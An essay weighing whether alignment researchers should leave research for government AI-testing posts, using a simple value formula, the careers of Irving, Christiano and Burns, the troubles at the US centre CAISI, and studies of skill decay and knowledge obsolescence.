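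Most alignment researchers lack policy experience. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations listed people who have it among the hardest to find, and one to three years of it seemed to be enough to make an impact. Gaining that much experience could take most of a two-year post. If a researcher spent the first year learning how government works and added no more value than the next-best hire, then added 10 units more than that hire in the second, the average gain would be only 5 units a year.

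MATS Research heard much the same in its interviews, although few of them were about governance. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, what powers regulators had, or how Congress differed from the executive branch. They could learn some of this by reading, but judging when to raise an issue or how to work with people who disagree usually takes experience inside government.

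Little evidence directly compares technical and governance hires. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring needs, found that public information on governance hiring was scarce and that the most comprehensive source was three years old. Some newer, unpublished data pointed to high demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge. An alignment researcher brings the technical understanding but not the policy knowledge.

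*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports that respondents valued a 5% improvement in US AI policy about as much as 13 technical AI academics. If value rises in proportion, one academic is worth an improvement of about 0.4%, so as a crude estimate, someone leaving research would need to improve policy by that much to break even. One commenter, who admitted to bias, found the comparison far too pessimistic about policy because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Nobody can measure a 0.4% improvement in a country's AI policy, so the survey is better evidence of what people in the field believe than of what a move into policy would achieve.

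### The case for moving more researchers

In 2024 Irving argued that all AI safety work was short of people but that technical work close to policy was "even more understaffed", especially at senior levels. If so, p0 is low for senior posts, because the next-best hire may be much less experienced or the post may stay empty. Irving was recruiting for the institute when he wrote this, but the claim is still plausible because the people MATS Research interviewed also described a shortage of researchers who could set a direction and supervise others. Most of these interviewees worked in technical organisations, though. Senior researchers are also hard to replace in the teams they leave, so the shortage increases both the benefit of moving and the loss to those teams.

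A government body can also be short of staff because it is short of money. The US government's AI testing centre, founded as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, receives $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to rebuild its expertise. Whether more applicants would help depends on whether a centre is short of money or of suitable applicants. If it has ten suitable applicants and money for two, an alignment researcher who gets a job takes it from someone else who could do it, so p0 is high. But if it has money to hire more suitable people than apply, the researcher fills a post that would otherwise stay empty.

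In May 2024, after several people had left OpenAI, one commentator urged staff at AI companies to consider moving to government. The commentator suggested that everyone on a company's governance team, and many technical researchers, should spend at least two hours thinking and writing about their alternatives. Governments were still unsure what to do, the commentator argued, so someone who could explain a specific threat to national security officials might have a real effect. People inside the companies had already thought much more about advanced AI than people in government had, and competition limited what they could change.

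This call was strongest for people who were unsure that their current work made much difference. If they were right to doubt it, r − r0 was small, and the policy job did not have to add much to be worth taking. The next-best hire for explaining threats to officials might be an analyst who has read the same research but knows less about how an AI company makes decisions. That knowledge was probably rarer in government in 2024 than it is now. UK AISI alone has since hired many people from the field, and a department that can already consult them gains less from having another researcher explain the threats.

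*Techies Wanted* argues that most of the policy roles it covers need neither an extensive political background nor unusual social skills. Congressional staff need adequate social and political skills but no great charisma, and federal employees mainly need patience with bureaucracy. Think tanks often have trouble finding good technical staff. Anyone who has ruled out policy for lack of political experience should probably reconsider.

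The essay also describes how low the technical bar for these jobs can be, so it does not follow that an alignment researcher should take one. For many think-tank posts, a bachelor's degree in computer science and a couple of AI classes would probably be enough. An experienced alignment researcher wastes research talent by taking such a post when a recent graduate could fill it. The same goes for federal roles in which most of the work has nothing to do with AI risk.

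The essay's argument is stronger for countries with few technical experts and little competition for technology policy jobs. The next-best hire there may have no technical training, and a researcher with the right citizenship and language could have a large influence on policy.

### The shortage of generalists

In 2026 several people involved in recruiting and training for AI safety argued that the field had a greater shortage of generalists and managers than of researchers. By generalists they mean people who run programmes, hire staff or help a leader get things done. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* supports part of this argument. Operations posts are among the hardest to fill, and for many generalist openings, almost none of the applicants meet the requirements. One good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers. Leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey also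 said good chiefs of staff were hard to find.

The shortage matters for policy jobs that consist mostly of management. Suppose a government institute has enough researchers but needs someone to keep projects on schedule and turn results into briefings for ministers. An alignment researcher would compete with civil servants who have done this for years. According to *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline*, several participants in a discussion of such roles thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to acquire. If they are right, the next-best hire is strong, and p − p0 could easily be negative.

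*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives less reason for hope about hiring outsiders. Finance and legal staff can come from any field, but people who manage research programmes usually need to know the field already. Experienced candidates from business often lack commitment to the mission, and committed candidates are often junior. An alignment researcher who is also a good manager may therefore have few competitors. But this evidence comes from AI safety organisations, and a government department can draw on many more experienced managers.

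People sometimes cite the generalist argument as a reason to leave research. Its supporters think an additional researcher now adds less than before, unless that researcher is among the most talented. If so, r − r0 is low for most researchers, and they give up little by moving. But being easy to replace in research does not make them good at management, so they may also add little in the new job.

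### Why the value falls as more people move

The first alignment researcher in a department can correct its worst mistakes. The next finds fewer left to correct, and the twentieth may spend much of the time rechecking what earlier recruits have checked. A minister will also read only so many briefings. As more researchers move, the runner-up for a new post is more likely to be another alignment researcher, so p0 rises. The research teams also have fewer people left to cover for each departure, so each move loses more research. The figures below are invented and assume a field of 100 researchers.

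| Person moving | Policy value added | Research lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Fifth | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Sixth | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Tenth | 1 | 5 | −4 |

More alignment researchers should move into policy, even though most should stay in research. For example, if five in 100 should work in policy and two already do, three more should move and the other 95 should stay. In 2024, Irving wrote that more technical safety researchers should work close to policy, but that it would be bad if all of them did.

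The advice is hard to follow without coordination. If 20 people hear that three more should move and each decides alone, all 20 may apply, or each may assume that the others will. The advice also goes out of date, because a recommendation that was right when two people had moved would be harmful after ten had, even if nothing else about the jobs had changed.

Each new researcher might add more than the last at first, then less as the team grows. One person can correct a draft, but building and running a serious test takes a team, so a fifth recruit may add more than the first. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes a similar effect in government, where teams that used their freedom to get results tended to receive more of it. With roughly 100 technical experts, UK AISI has probably passed the point where each ordinary recruit makes the next more valuable, though Irving still wanted more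 research directors in 2026. CAISI is much smaller and might gain more from its next recruit. But it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so that recruit would probably achieve less than the post could allow.

The main objection to the May 2024 call was that the harm to safety at AI companies grows as more people leave. One critic feared that the companies would end up with almost nobody who took safety seriously. The commentator agreed that this would be a danger if a large share of such people left, but expected better pay, faster work and less bureaucracy to keep too many of them at the companies anyway. The objection is weak for the first few departures. If one member of an eight-person safety team leaves, seven can still object to a dangerous release, but if six leave, the company may find it easy to overrule the remaining two.

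## Three alignment researchers who joined government

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns all left alignment research for government bodies that test AI. Irving spent about two years at UK AISI and did more research there than he had expected. Christiano went to its American counterpart, stayed through a change of president, and later returned to research while keeping a part-time government role. Burns was supposed to direct the American centre but lost the job within days. The share of a post's potential value that the researcher can realise, q in the formula, varied widely among the three, for reasons that had little to do with their ability.

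Three people are too few to estimate how often such moves succeed, and the public knows about these three because they were prominent. All were senior, so their experience is a poor guide for someone joining as one of many testers. People also rarely publish accounts of years they wasted, and Irving's story comes almost entirely from Irving. Much of Christiano's comes from Christiano and from an organisation that had just appointed him.

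### Geoffrey Irving at UK AISI

Irving had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at UK AISI, and started there in April 2024.

In 2024 Irving gave two reasons for joining government. The first was that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself. He was hopeful about many safety methods, given enough time, but each still had to pass some important milestone before anyone could rely on it. Another researcher at DeepMind could improve the methods but could not provide more time to develop them. He thought governments might provide it by helping companies coordinate on safer choices when the market pushed each of them to hurry. His second reason was the shortage of senior researchers in technical work close to policy.

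On this view, policy work makes alignment research more valuable, because a method that needs five more years is worth little if researchers don't have that long. Someone who accepts the argument could rate alignment research very highly and still leave it. Irving also consulted many people before deciding, and all but one thought UK AISI was the better choice. Asking them was better than relying on his own judgement alone, though friends and colleagues often share a researcher's assumptions.

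He expected to give up technical research to advise on policy, because the safety work he wanted to do seemed best done at an AI developer, which had the newest models and the computing power.

This forecast was wrong. While he was still deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on, since others at the institute were already running evaluations. When someone asked for his ideas, he filled a whiteboard with topics. Soon after he arrived, the institute set up a team for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Later in 2024, he spent most of his time researching safety cases for loss of control, working out what a developer would have to show about models too weak to do severe harm, and what more about models strong enough for their aims to matter. Most alignment researchers would recognise this as part of their field.

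His work became broader over the two years. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving estimates that his technical advice was at first about 80% narrow, on safety cases, and 20% broad, on topics from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. By the end it was 20% narrow, on alignment, and 80% broad, across most of the institute's research teams.

The broad work was still technical, so he had not exchanged research for politics. But someone who advises many teams has less time to develop their own ideas, and he probably gave up more research as he rose from research director to chief scientist, because colleagues bring a chief scientist all kinds of questions. A researcher who accepts a government post because the first few months look like research can expect to spend a smaller share of their time on research if they are promoted.

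Irving now calls his original expectation "a bad take". He still thinks some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs training at full scale or complete access to the internals of the most advanced models. But people in companies easily come to see this work as the important part of the field. He attributes this partly to the companies' real advantages in such work and partly to culture and groupthink. Independent groups can try strategies that the companies neglect.

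Suppose a researcher expects to lose 0.6 units of research a year by joining government, where one unit is a year of their direct output. If they can continue half of that research, the loss is 0.3 units, and the policy work has to achieve only half as much to be worthwhile, ignoring any difficulty in returning to research later. A researcher who makes Irving's mistake might turn down a good post. However, Irving could choose much of his own agenda, which a new tester usually can't. He was also about to found an independent research organisation when he wrote this, so he had reason to think well of independent research.

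He adds that some of UK AISI's work is good because it happens inside the government, and some because the institute is an independent research organisation full of talented people. A nonprofit could provide the second kind of value. The calculation already counts that part as research the person has kept, so counting it again as policy value would overstate the value of working in government.

The value of Irving's post also changed while he held it. He thinks the range of useful things a government could do about AI seemed to shrink for some time and has recently expanded enormously, and that friction with the rest of government has in many ways decreased. Someone who left the same job at the low point might have written a much gloomier account.

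In 2026 he decided to leave for family reasons and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research and to continue advising UK AISI. The nonprofit will pursue several approaches at once, because he doesn't think any single one is very likely to work. He therefore seems to have lost little research after the post ended (L in the formula). But he had never really stopped doing research, and few people can found an organisation instead of applying to one.

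### Paul Christiano and the American institute

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. The project he launched there to evaluate advanced models became METR.

In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his job was to design and run tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and to contribute guidance on testing and on reducing risks.

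This move took him further from his research than Irving's did. ARC looks for theoretical explanations of a neural network's behaviour that are precise enough to predict when it will change, for example when a model that is truthful in training will stop being truthful in use. The government job drew on his experience with evaluations but left little room for theory, so nearly all the theoretical work he would otherwise have done counts as forgone research.

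ARC continued its research without its founder, Christiano. A copy of its website kept by Longterm Wiki describes research from 2025, when he was in government. His colleagues may therefore have done some of the work he would have done, but they might have progressed faster with him there. He had also chosen their research direction, so some of their work in 2025 may have been a delayed result of his own.

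His public writing seems to have been hard to replace. In the LessWrong discussion under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one commenter had the impression that Christiano largely stopped commenting there around the time he joined the government, and thought he had traded his public voice for influence. Another often wondered what Christiano would think of some new idea and did not know whose posts would be the closest substitute. This commenter thought of Irving, but he posted much less. Irving had also gone into government, in the same month as Christiano. When several senior people make the same move, some of them are each other's replacements, so a researcher who works out r0 by listing people who could take over should check how many of them are leaving too.

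Outsiders can't easily judge what Christiano achieved in government. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his next appointment in September 2026, it credited him with evaluating advanced models and working on ways to reduce their risks under two administrations. That describes his duties, not his results, and the foundation had reason to praise him. He stayed when the Trump administration took over in January 2025 and when it removed "safety" from the institute's name that June. A technical expert's post can evidently survive a sharp political change, but this doesn't show how often officials acted on the expert's advice.

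In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director and kept one day a week at CAISI as a special government employee, a category for temporary and part-time federal staff. He planned to concentrate on ARC's research for six months and left open whether he would later do more advising. He gave ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI could do the work itself, but thought success would reduce the risk of an AI takeover so much that few other options competed with it. He had done both kinds of work, and he chose research for most of his week when governments were paying much more attention to AI than in 2024. However, he founded ARC, so his estimate of its prospects may be generous.

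Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, in September 2026. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

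The Foundation cited his time in government as one of his qualifications for the company's board, though a board seat is not a policy job. The formula covers only the time spent in the government post, so it leaves out later opportunities like this one. The value of this one depends on whether the committee can overrule the company. One commenter on LessWrong quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a model's release, but another doubted that the company would obey.

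Some alignment researchers objected to the appointment. One argued on LessWrong that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and that joining a board commits a person not to speak frankly about them. The commenter who thought Christiano had given up his voice years earlier replied, in effect, that it made sense for some people to work inside powerful institutions while others stayed independent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that in November, after his appointment, Christiano called for AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. This is a strong demand to make of a company whose parent's board he sits on, and so far it counts against the prediction that he would keep quiet.

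The new role severely restricted his government work. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI but would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Testing models had been the main part of his job in 2024. He could still help with standards and general advice, but he could no longer help CAISI with its main task of testing models, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

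It is unclear whether he still had the government role by the end of November 2026. MATS's undated profile, *Paul Christiano*, lists both the ARC and CAISI positions. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduced him on 16 November as head of ARC and former head of AI safety at the American institute, and did not mention a current government post. That is weak evidence that he had left, since a podcast introduction can easily omit a job of one day a week.

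### Collin Burns and a job that lasted days

Burns had worked on alignment at OpenAI and then Anthropic. At OpenAI he led research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI. He was offered more authority than Irving or Christiano, who had both joined under someone else.

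There are two published accounts of what went wrong. Mitchell (2026) reports the Commerce Department's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. While Burns was going through the formalities of joining, the department instead selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

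In the other account, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* attributes to *The Washington Post*, Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to the company. By then, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the national security supply chain.

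The accounts differ on whether Burns had already become director or had yet to start. They don't contradict each other on the reason, because "a different direction" could describe almost any decision. The second account explains the decision more plausibly. Departments seldom replace a director within days of choosing one unless something new has come up, and a dispute with his last employer would be an obvious example. But the Commerce Department has not confirmed that explanation.

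Burns gave up a research job at one of the companies building the most advanced models and got essentially no chance to do the work he had been chosen for, so his q was close to zero. His ability hardly mattered, since a brilliant director can do about as little in four days as a mediocre one.

A dismissal this quick still loses less research than a post that fails slowly. Suppose a researcher's absence reduces research by 0.6 units a year, and they need six months after the post ends to find a research job and get going again, which loses another 0.3. If the government dismisses them after four days, the total loss is about 0.3 units. If they stay for two years in a job where nobody uses their advice, it is 1.5. Being dismissed is more humiliating, but staying loses five times as much research, and the researcher may take a long time to notice.

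The risk to Burns was at least partly foreseeable, because the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon had been public since February. A university candidate with the same skills would have been much less at risk, so q depends on the person as well as the institution. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI and kept his post under the same president, so having worked at an AI company was not disqualifying by itself, and the problem seems to have been Anthropic in particular. (Christiano says he held no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST.)

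If the *Post*'s account is right, the department that chose Burns had not made sure the White House would accept him. Before resigning from a research job, a researcher in a similar position should ask who could still veto the appointment and whether they have agreed to it. Asking takes little effort, though even a clear answer wouldn't remove the risk.

### What happened to the centre Burns was meant to lead

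Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, after about three months in the job. A Commerce Department spokesperson told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as acting director of CAISI. According to SAN, Fall was the third chief the centre had lost in about a year. The department said at the time that it might name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

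Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes this as a delicate moment, when Washington is rethinking how to police the most advanced models. A technical researcher can work under an acting director, but someone has to argue for the budget, settle disputes with other agencies and persuade companies to hand over their models. An acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time for that work.

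Meanwhile the government took away one of the centre's main ways of being useful. On 1 May CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. A letter dated 26 June, released by Senator Ted Budd's office (2026), refers to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. Budd asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible". In August other members of Congress asked about the halt, and as of November the centre had not resumed publishing.

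There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help people who want to do the same, and Budd agreed with the administration's aim of securing critical systems. Officials can also act on a classified report, and might take it more seriously than a public one. But the people outside government who most need the results can't read it. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests and help companies avoid unsafe models. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes and makes it harder for officials to ignore or misdescribe a result they dislike.

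In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by *The Information* that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They were to report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's brief appointment. A White House official attributed the planned transfer to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

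In November ABC News carried an Associated Press story that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect the current staff. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

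Either effect could be large. A tester whose results reach the president's advisers the same day may achieve more than one whose report waits in a department's approval process. If those advisers want only convenient results, the tester achieves nothing and may do harm by lending a technical reputation to a decision already made. That harm would make the policy value negative, which is worse than a low q. An informal arrangement makes the danger harder to judge, because there may be no written rule about who can change a finding. Such an arrangement also depends heavily on individuals. The Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Cairncross less than six weeks after the reported plan to place officials under him (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*).

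A researcher has to estimate q from these possibilities before accepting a two-year post like this. The probabilities below are invented.

| What happens to the post | Chance | Share of its promise realised | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works as planned | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| The researcher can advise officials but not publish | 30% | 50% | 0.15 |
| New leaders ignore the work | 20% | 0% | 0 |
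| Total | | | 0.65 |

If the move reduces research by 0.6 units in each of two years, and by another 0.3 units afterwards, the loss spread over those two years is 0.75 units a year. If the post were certain to work as planned, the researcher would have to add policy value worth 0.75 units a year more than the next-best hire would. If the probability of that, q, is 0.65, the required value rises by about half, to about 1.15 units a year. A researcher who asked only about the job description would have missed this difference.

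The researcher can change some of these numbers. A written agreement letting them publish methods, even if particular results stay secret, would protect part of the value in the second row. They could also decide in advance what would make them leave. Resigning after six months of being ignored, rather than serving the full two years, would cut the research lost during the post by about three quarters.

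UK AISI has been a steadier place to work. It also changed its name, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, in February 2025, but it has continued to publish its evaluations. In April 2026, ministers quoted its results on Claude Mythos Preview within days, and anyone could read the same results and ask whether the ministers' response was adequate. Irving was still recruiting for the institute as he left, so his praise of it deserves some skepticism, but its public record supports him on this point.

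Its q is below one as well. Its testers depend on companies for early access to models, which Anthropic withheld for Mythos 5.1. A future British government could also restrict what they publish. Still, judging by 2026, a researcher with equally good offers from both would need CAISI to promise considerably more before choosing it. The best argument for choosing CAISI anyway is that most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so the same advice could matter more there if followed.

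## How fast research skill goes out of date

Irving and Christiano each spent about two years in government before turning back towards research. Someone returning after that long may work slowly at first, and the research they don't get done as a result is part of L, the loss that continues after a policy post ends.

Researchers who return from policy work may have forgotten skills they stopped using, and the field may have adopted methods they never learned. People usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it, but they have to learn a new method from scratch. A researcher who mostly needs to relearn old skills will therefore recover sooner than one who mostly needs to learn new methods.

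### A simple model of each loss

Suppose a researcher needs to know 100 things to work at full speed, such as how to run a certain kind of experiment or why a popular method fails. The rates below are invented.

Suppose a researcher knows 100 things and each year forgets a share f of those they still remember. After t years, they remember 100 × (1 − f)^t. At 10% a year, they remember 81 after two years.

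If the field replaces a share g of the 100 things each year, 100 × (1 − g)^t of the original things are still in use after t years. At 30% a year, 49 are still in use after two years, and new ones have replaced the other 51.

Forgetting a method that nobody uses any more costs nothing, so only the 49 surviving things matter. The researcher remembers 81% of them:

100 × (1 − f)^t × (1 − g)^t = 100 × 0.81 × 0.49 ≈ 40

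They have to learn 51 new things and relearn 9 old ones. If a new thing takes two days and an old one half a day, catching up takes about 107 working days, or five months. They spend fewer than five of those days relearning. If they forgot half as fast, they would save about two days, while if the field moved half as fast, they would save more than 40.

But some of a researcher's skills go out of date faster than others. The rates in this table are also invented, and are for someone whose policy job involves no technical work.

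| Ability | Forgotten per year | Outdated per year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and tools | 10% | 25% | 46% |
| Knowledge of current results | 10% | 40% | 29% |
| Judgment about which problems matter | 2% | 10% | 78% |
| Mathematical ability | 10% | 1% | 79% |
| Contacts | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Knowledge of current results loses the most value, because it goes out of date even if the researcher remembers all of it. Mathematical theorems, however, stay true, so a returning theorist mainly has to recover fluency. Contacts weaken when people stop talking or change jobs, although a government post brings new ones.

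It is hardest to estimate how quickly research judgment goes out of date. Knowing what would count as good evidence that a model is honest probably stays useful for years, but knowing which experiments are feasible may not. For example, Claude Mythos Preview usually succeeded at cyber tasks that had defeated every model a year earlier. Someone who had last worked with models in 2024 might have dismissed a study as impossible when a colleague could have run it that week. They might also not notice the mistake, whereas they would notice outdated code because it fails to run.

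### What people forget

Psychologists have measured forgetting for over a century, mostly on tasks far simpler than research. The best-known meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, is by Arthur and colleagues (1998). They combined experiments that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reprints their results:

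| Time without practice | Average change in performance (standard deviations) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | +0.02 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

A fall of one standard deviation is large. It takes an average person down to about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

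The table combines results from different experiments rather than following one group of people over time. The loss after two weeks is bigger than the loss after a year, presumably because the experiments used different tasks and people. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year, so the figure closest to a two-year post is one of the least certain. The tasks included memorising nonsense syllables and following a moving target, neither of which has much to do with alignment research.

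Tatel ran a larger meta-analysis, using 457 sources, of skills that involve movement, such as surgical procedures and sports. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month of little or no use, and speed by about 0.06. At a constant rate, accuracy would be about 2.1 standard deviations lower after two years, and speed about 1.7 lower. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article with the same monthly rates, reports that people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and in speed after about 13 months.

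There are several reasons not to apply these rates literally to a returning researcher, which would imply that they keep little of their training. Only 14 of the 493 gaps in Tatel's data were longer than a year. People also lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones. And the studies measure the loss of skills people gained in a course of training, while an alignment researcher has usually used the same skills at work for years.

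Professionals who stop practising are a closer comparison, although the evidence on them is weaker. Tatel describes a study of surgical trainees who had taken time out for research, which is nearly the reverse of a researcher's move into policy. Both the trainees and their supervisors thought the trainees' technical skills had slipped. Another study found that military doctors returning from deployment lacked confidence in routine and acute procedures, especially those they had rarely performed while away. Both studies relied on people's impressions. A third study tested performance and found that only 5% of medical students could pass a first aid and basic life support assessment two years after certification.

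The evidence on relearning is more encouraging. Tatel's review of early experiments concludes that people performed worse after a long break but relearned the skill in less time than they had taken to learn it. In one such experiment, reported in 1906, a psychologist named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days. The experimenters often used only themselves or a few colleagues as subjects, so the size of the time saving is unknown. The experiments still support assuming that relearning a skill takes less time than learning it for the first time.

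Occasional practice also seems to slow the loss of skill. In Tatel's data, people with occasional chances to perform a task lost accuracy more slowly than people with none, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. The effect was clear only for accuracy, and people who got such chances may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding gives a researcher in a policy job some reason to keep running small experiments, even if the results are never worth publishing.

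### How quickly a field moves on

Economists became interested in the obsolescence of knowledge partly because childcare interrupts careers. A historian who takes two years off can probably pick up an unfinished book, while a physicist may find that others have solved the problem. *Obsolescence of knowledge and career publication profiles* (McDowell, 1982) measured how fast knowledge goes out of date by the rate at which scholars stop citing older work. The rate was higher in physics and chemistry than in history and English, which suggests that the same absence sets a physicist back more than a historian.

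*Knowledge Obsolescence and Women's Occupational Sorting* (McFarland and Pearlman, 2020) uses citations from many fields over several decades to build a newer measure of how fast knowledge goes out of date. Women were less common in occupations and university subjects where knowledge dated faster. This would make sense if people who expect a career break avoid fields where a break would do more harm to their careers. But fields differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only indirect evidence of how much harm a break does.

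By this measure, AI knowledge would probably go out of date at least as fast as physics knowledge, but citations may exaggerate how much a returning researcher has to learn. Scientists stop citing some methods because everybody knows them, and someone who learned such a method years ago is still up to date on it. Reference lists in a fast-growing field also lean towards recent work because most papers are recent, even if the older work is still useful.

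Job advertisements are a more direct measure, since employers list the skills they want. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared about 22.7 million American advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it was common in 2019 and had either been absent in 2007 or become at least 20 times more frequent. They compared advertisements by the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, so that a change in who was hiring would not be mistaken for a change in the work.

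In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% in fields such as education and law. In computing and engineering, the share was about 41% both for entry-level jobs and for jobs requiring 12 or more years of experience. About 16% of the computing and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that had since become obsolete, such as Adobe Flash, once a common tool for web animation.

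These changes took 12 years. If new skills had arrived at a constant rate, only about 10% of computing jobs would have required something new after two years, so an ordinary programmer could take a two-year break without missing much. The same break could set an alignment researcher back more. Job advertisements might list "machine learning" at both the start and end of the period even if the methods had changed completely. Being slightly out of date also matters more in research, because a result is worth little if someone has already published it, while an employer can tolerate a programmer who uses last year's tools.

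Programmers also seem able to catch up quickly. Deming and Noray cite Horton and Tambe (2019), who studied what happened after Apple announced it would no longer support Flash. Demand for Flash skills soon collapsed, but programmers' wages did not suffer because they quickly learned other skills. However, they were working throughout, so they had a reason to learn and colleagues to learn from.

### Does a faster field make absence more costly?

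McDowell's comparison suggests that it does, and so does the model of 100 things. Deming and Noray use a different model, in which the answer is no. Pay in a worker's t-th year depends on productivity, which they write as:

(H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

In Deming and Noray's model, H is what the worker learned at university, a is what they learn each year on the job, and Δ is the share of tasks that are new each year. The model is easy to apply to an absence, though Deming and Noray did not design it for that. If H is 10, a is 1 and Δ is 10%, a worker who stayed has a productivity of 12 × 0.81, or about 9.7, after two years. A worker who was away and learned nothing has 10 × 0.81, or 8.1. The absent worker is 17% behind, and would still be 17% behind if Δ were 30%, because new tasks reduce the value of both workers' old skills by the same proportion.

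In Deming and Noray's model, a new task is new to everyone, including the people who stayed in research, whereas in the model of 100 things, those colleagues learn each new method as it arrives and have mastered it by the time the researcher returns. The second model seems closer to life on an alignment team, at least for methods the team uses every week. The first is closer when a new kind of AI model makes everyone's experience less relevant at once. A researcher who returned just after such a change would have less to catch up on than one who returned just before it.

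Deming and Noray's results on pay are consistent with experience losing value in fast-changing work. Graduates in computer science and engineering earn about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. This advantage shrinks among those in technical jobs, while it grows with age among those with the same degrees in other occupations. Pay is a poor measure of how much good someone does, and people who leave technical work may differ from those who stay. Still, the pattern fits the idea that technical training can stay useful in a policy career long after the person could no longer do frontier research.

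### Coming back to a different topic

A returning researcher may have to choose a new topic because others have finished the old project or the field has lost interest in it. Changing topic puts scientists at a measurable disadvantage. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature*, Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 25.8 million papers. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its author had cited before. The resulting pivot score ran from zero, for an author who kept drawing on the same mixture of journals, to one, for an author who drew on entirely different journals.

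"The pivot penalty in research" measures how far scientists' papers move from their earlier work, and counts a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers that moved the least were hits 7.4% of the time, and papers that moved the furthest were hits 2.2% of the time. The penalty also appeared when an outside event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew scientists into a new subject, so it doesn't come only from people abandoning a topic because their work was going badly.

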